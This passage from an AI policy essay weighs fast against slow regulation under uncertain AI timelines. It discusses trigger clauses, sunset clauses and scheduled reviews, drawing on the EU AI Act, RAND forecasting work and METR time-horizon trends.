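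Real forecasts fall on both sides of these break-even points. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which would make the slow policy and the well-designed mixture equally good in this example. It also breaks down Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of a 63% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2033, the end of the next presidential term. That would narrowly favour the fast policy, though the two estimates use different definitions and periods.

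### How each mistake does damage

Fast measures can lock in bad rules if AI arrives late, as the hurried Patriot Act did with surveillance powers. They also give people time to find workarounds, as Nvidia did when it designed the H800 chip to fall within US export limits.

Supporters of fast measures may also lose credibility. Clark saw the fight over California's SB 1047 as a preview of the backlash that mandatory testing could provoke. Warnings tied to a single year are especially risky, because most people treat that year as a deadline. Forethought expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

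Slow measures can take effect too late if advanced AI arrives early. The EU's technical standards, for example, would be too late if companies needed them before the end of 2026. Slow measures can also regulate the wrong thing, as the AI Act would have if legislators had not rewritten it.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a failure to prepare is obvious once something has gone wrong, but nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented. The fear of a catastrophe could therefore justify almost any precaution if officials never asked what harm it would do.

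Sarma and colleagues suggest using different timelines for different kinds of policy. Security measures should be designed for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because an unneeded testing team is a much smaller problem than a dangerous model that nobody was ready for. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, although governments need to build the programmes in advance. This is sensible, but waiting to help workers depends on job losses being gradual. If AI automated many office jobs within a year, the first clear statistics might appear after most of the damage was done.

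They also recommend investing in expertise, testing and international forums, which would be useful whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States avoid disaster and keep its options open instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This strategy is close to radical optionality and has the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues concede that much of the preparation they describe might not be ready on the shortest timelines.

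### Triggers, expiry dates and reviews

Legislators can also limit the damage from a wrong forecast by writing laws that adjust to events. A trigger clause, for example, makes the start of a rule depend on evidence instead of a predicted date.

The European Commission proposed a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties, but legislators rejected it. Companies would have had only 6 or 12 months to comply once the Commission decided that they had enough support, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* noted that the deadline could have shifted, because the Commission could have started this period early.

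A trigger can also fail because nobody measures the condition. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's results help somewhat with the first condition. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months. The second condition is much harder to check, because writing code is only part of research and AI companies hold most of the evidence.

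Even when somebody measures a condition, officials may not act on it. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would therefore use such indicators to prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response. This avoids overreacting to a misleading test, but it also lets officials keep reassessing without acting.

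Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, and that monitoring without steady funding dwindles to occasional check-ins. A good trigger clause should therefore specify who takes the measurements, provide funding for them, and set a final start date, as the Commission's proposal did.

Sunset clauses are most useful against rules that turn out to be premature. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" had a ten-year limit. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to renew it as part of a larger bill, but that bill failed and the ban expired in September, even though Congress had not concluded that it was ineffective. The Patriot Act's sunset clauses failed in the opposite way, because Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent. An AI rule could also expire just before it is needed, as the proposed ban on selling Blackwell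 chips to China could in mid-2028.

Scheduled reviews carry less risk of ending a useful rule by accident, but they can be too slow. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, required the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. At the current rate measured by METR, time horizons would double about 13 times between evaluations. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so an evaluation on the original date would have only a year of evidence about them.

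The EU changed the law before that evaluation, but acting quickly did not guarantee a good revision. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus left the excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place and only gave the EU more time. Policymakers can likewise use a review to postpone a difficult decision.

Legislators could reduce the delay by tying reviews to events as well as dates. For example, a law could require a review every two years or within 60 days of a serious incident, whichever came first. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* similarly calls for regulation that responds quickly to changing conditions. The law would still need a good definition of "serious". California's definition, for instance, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.
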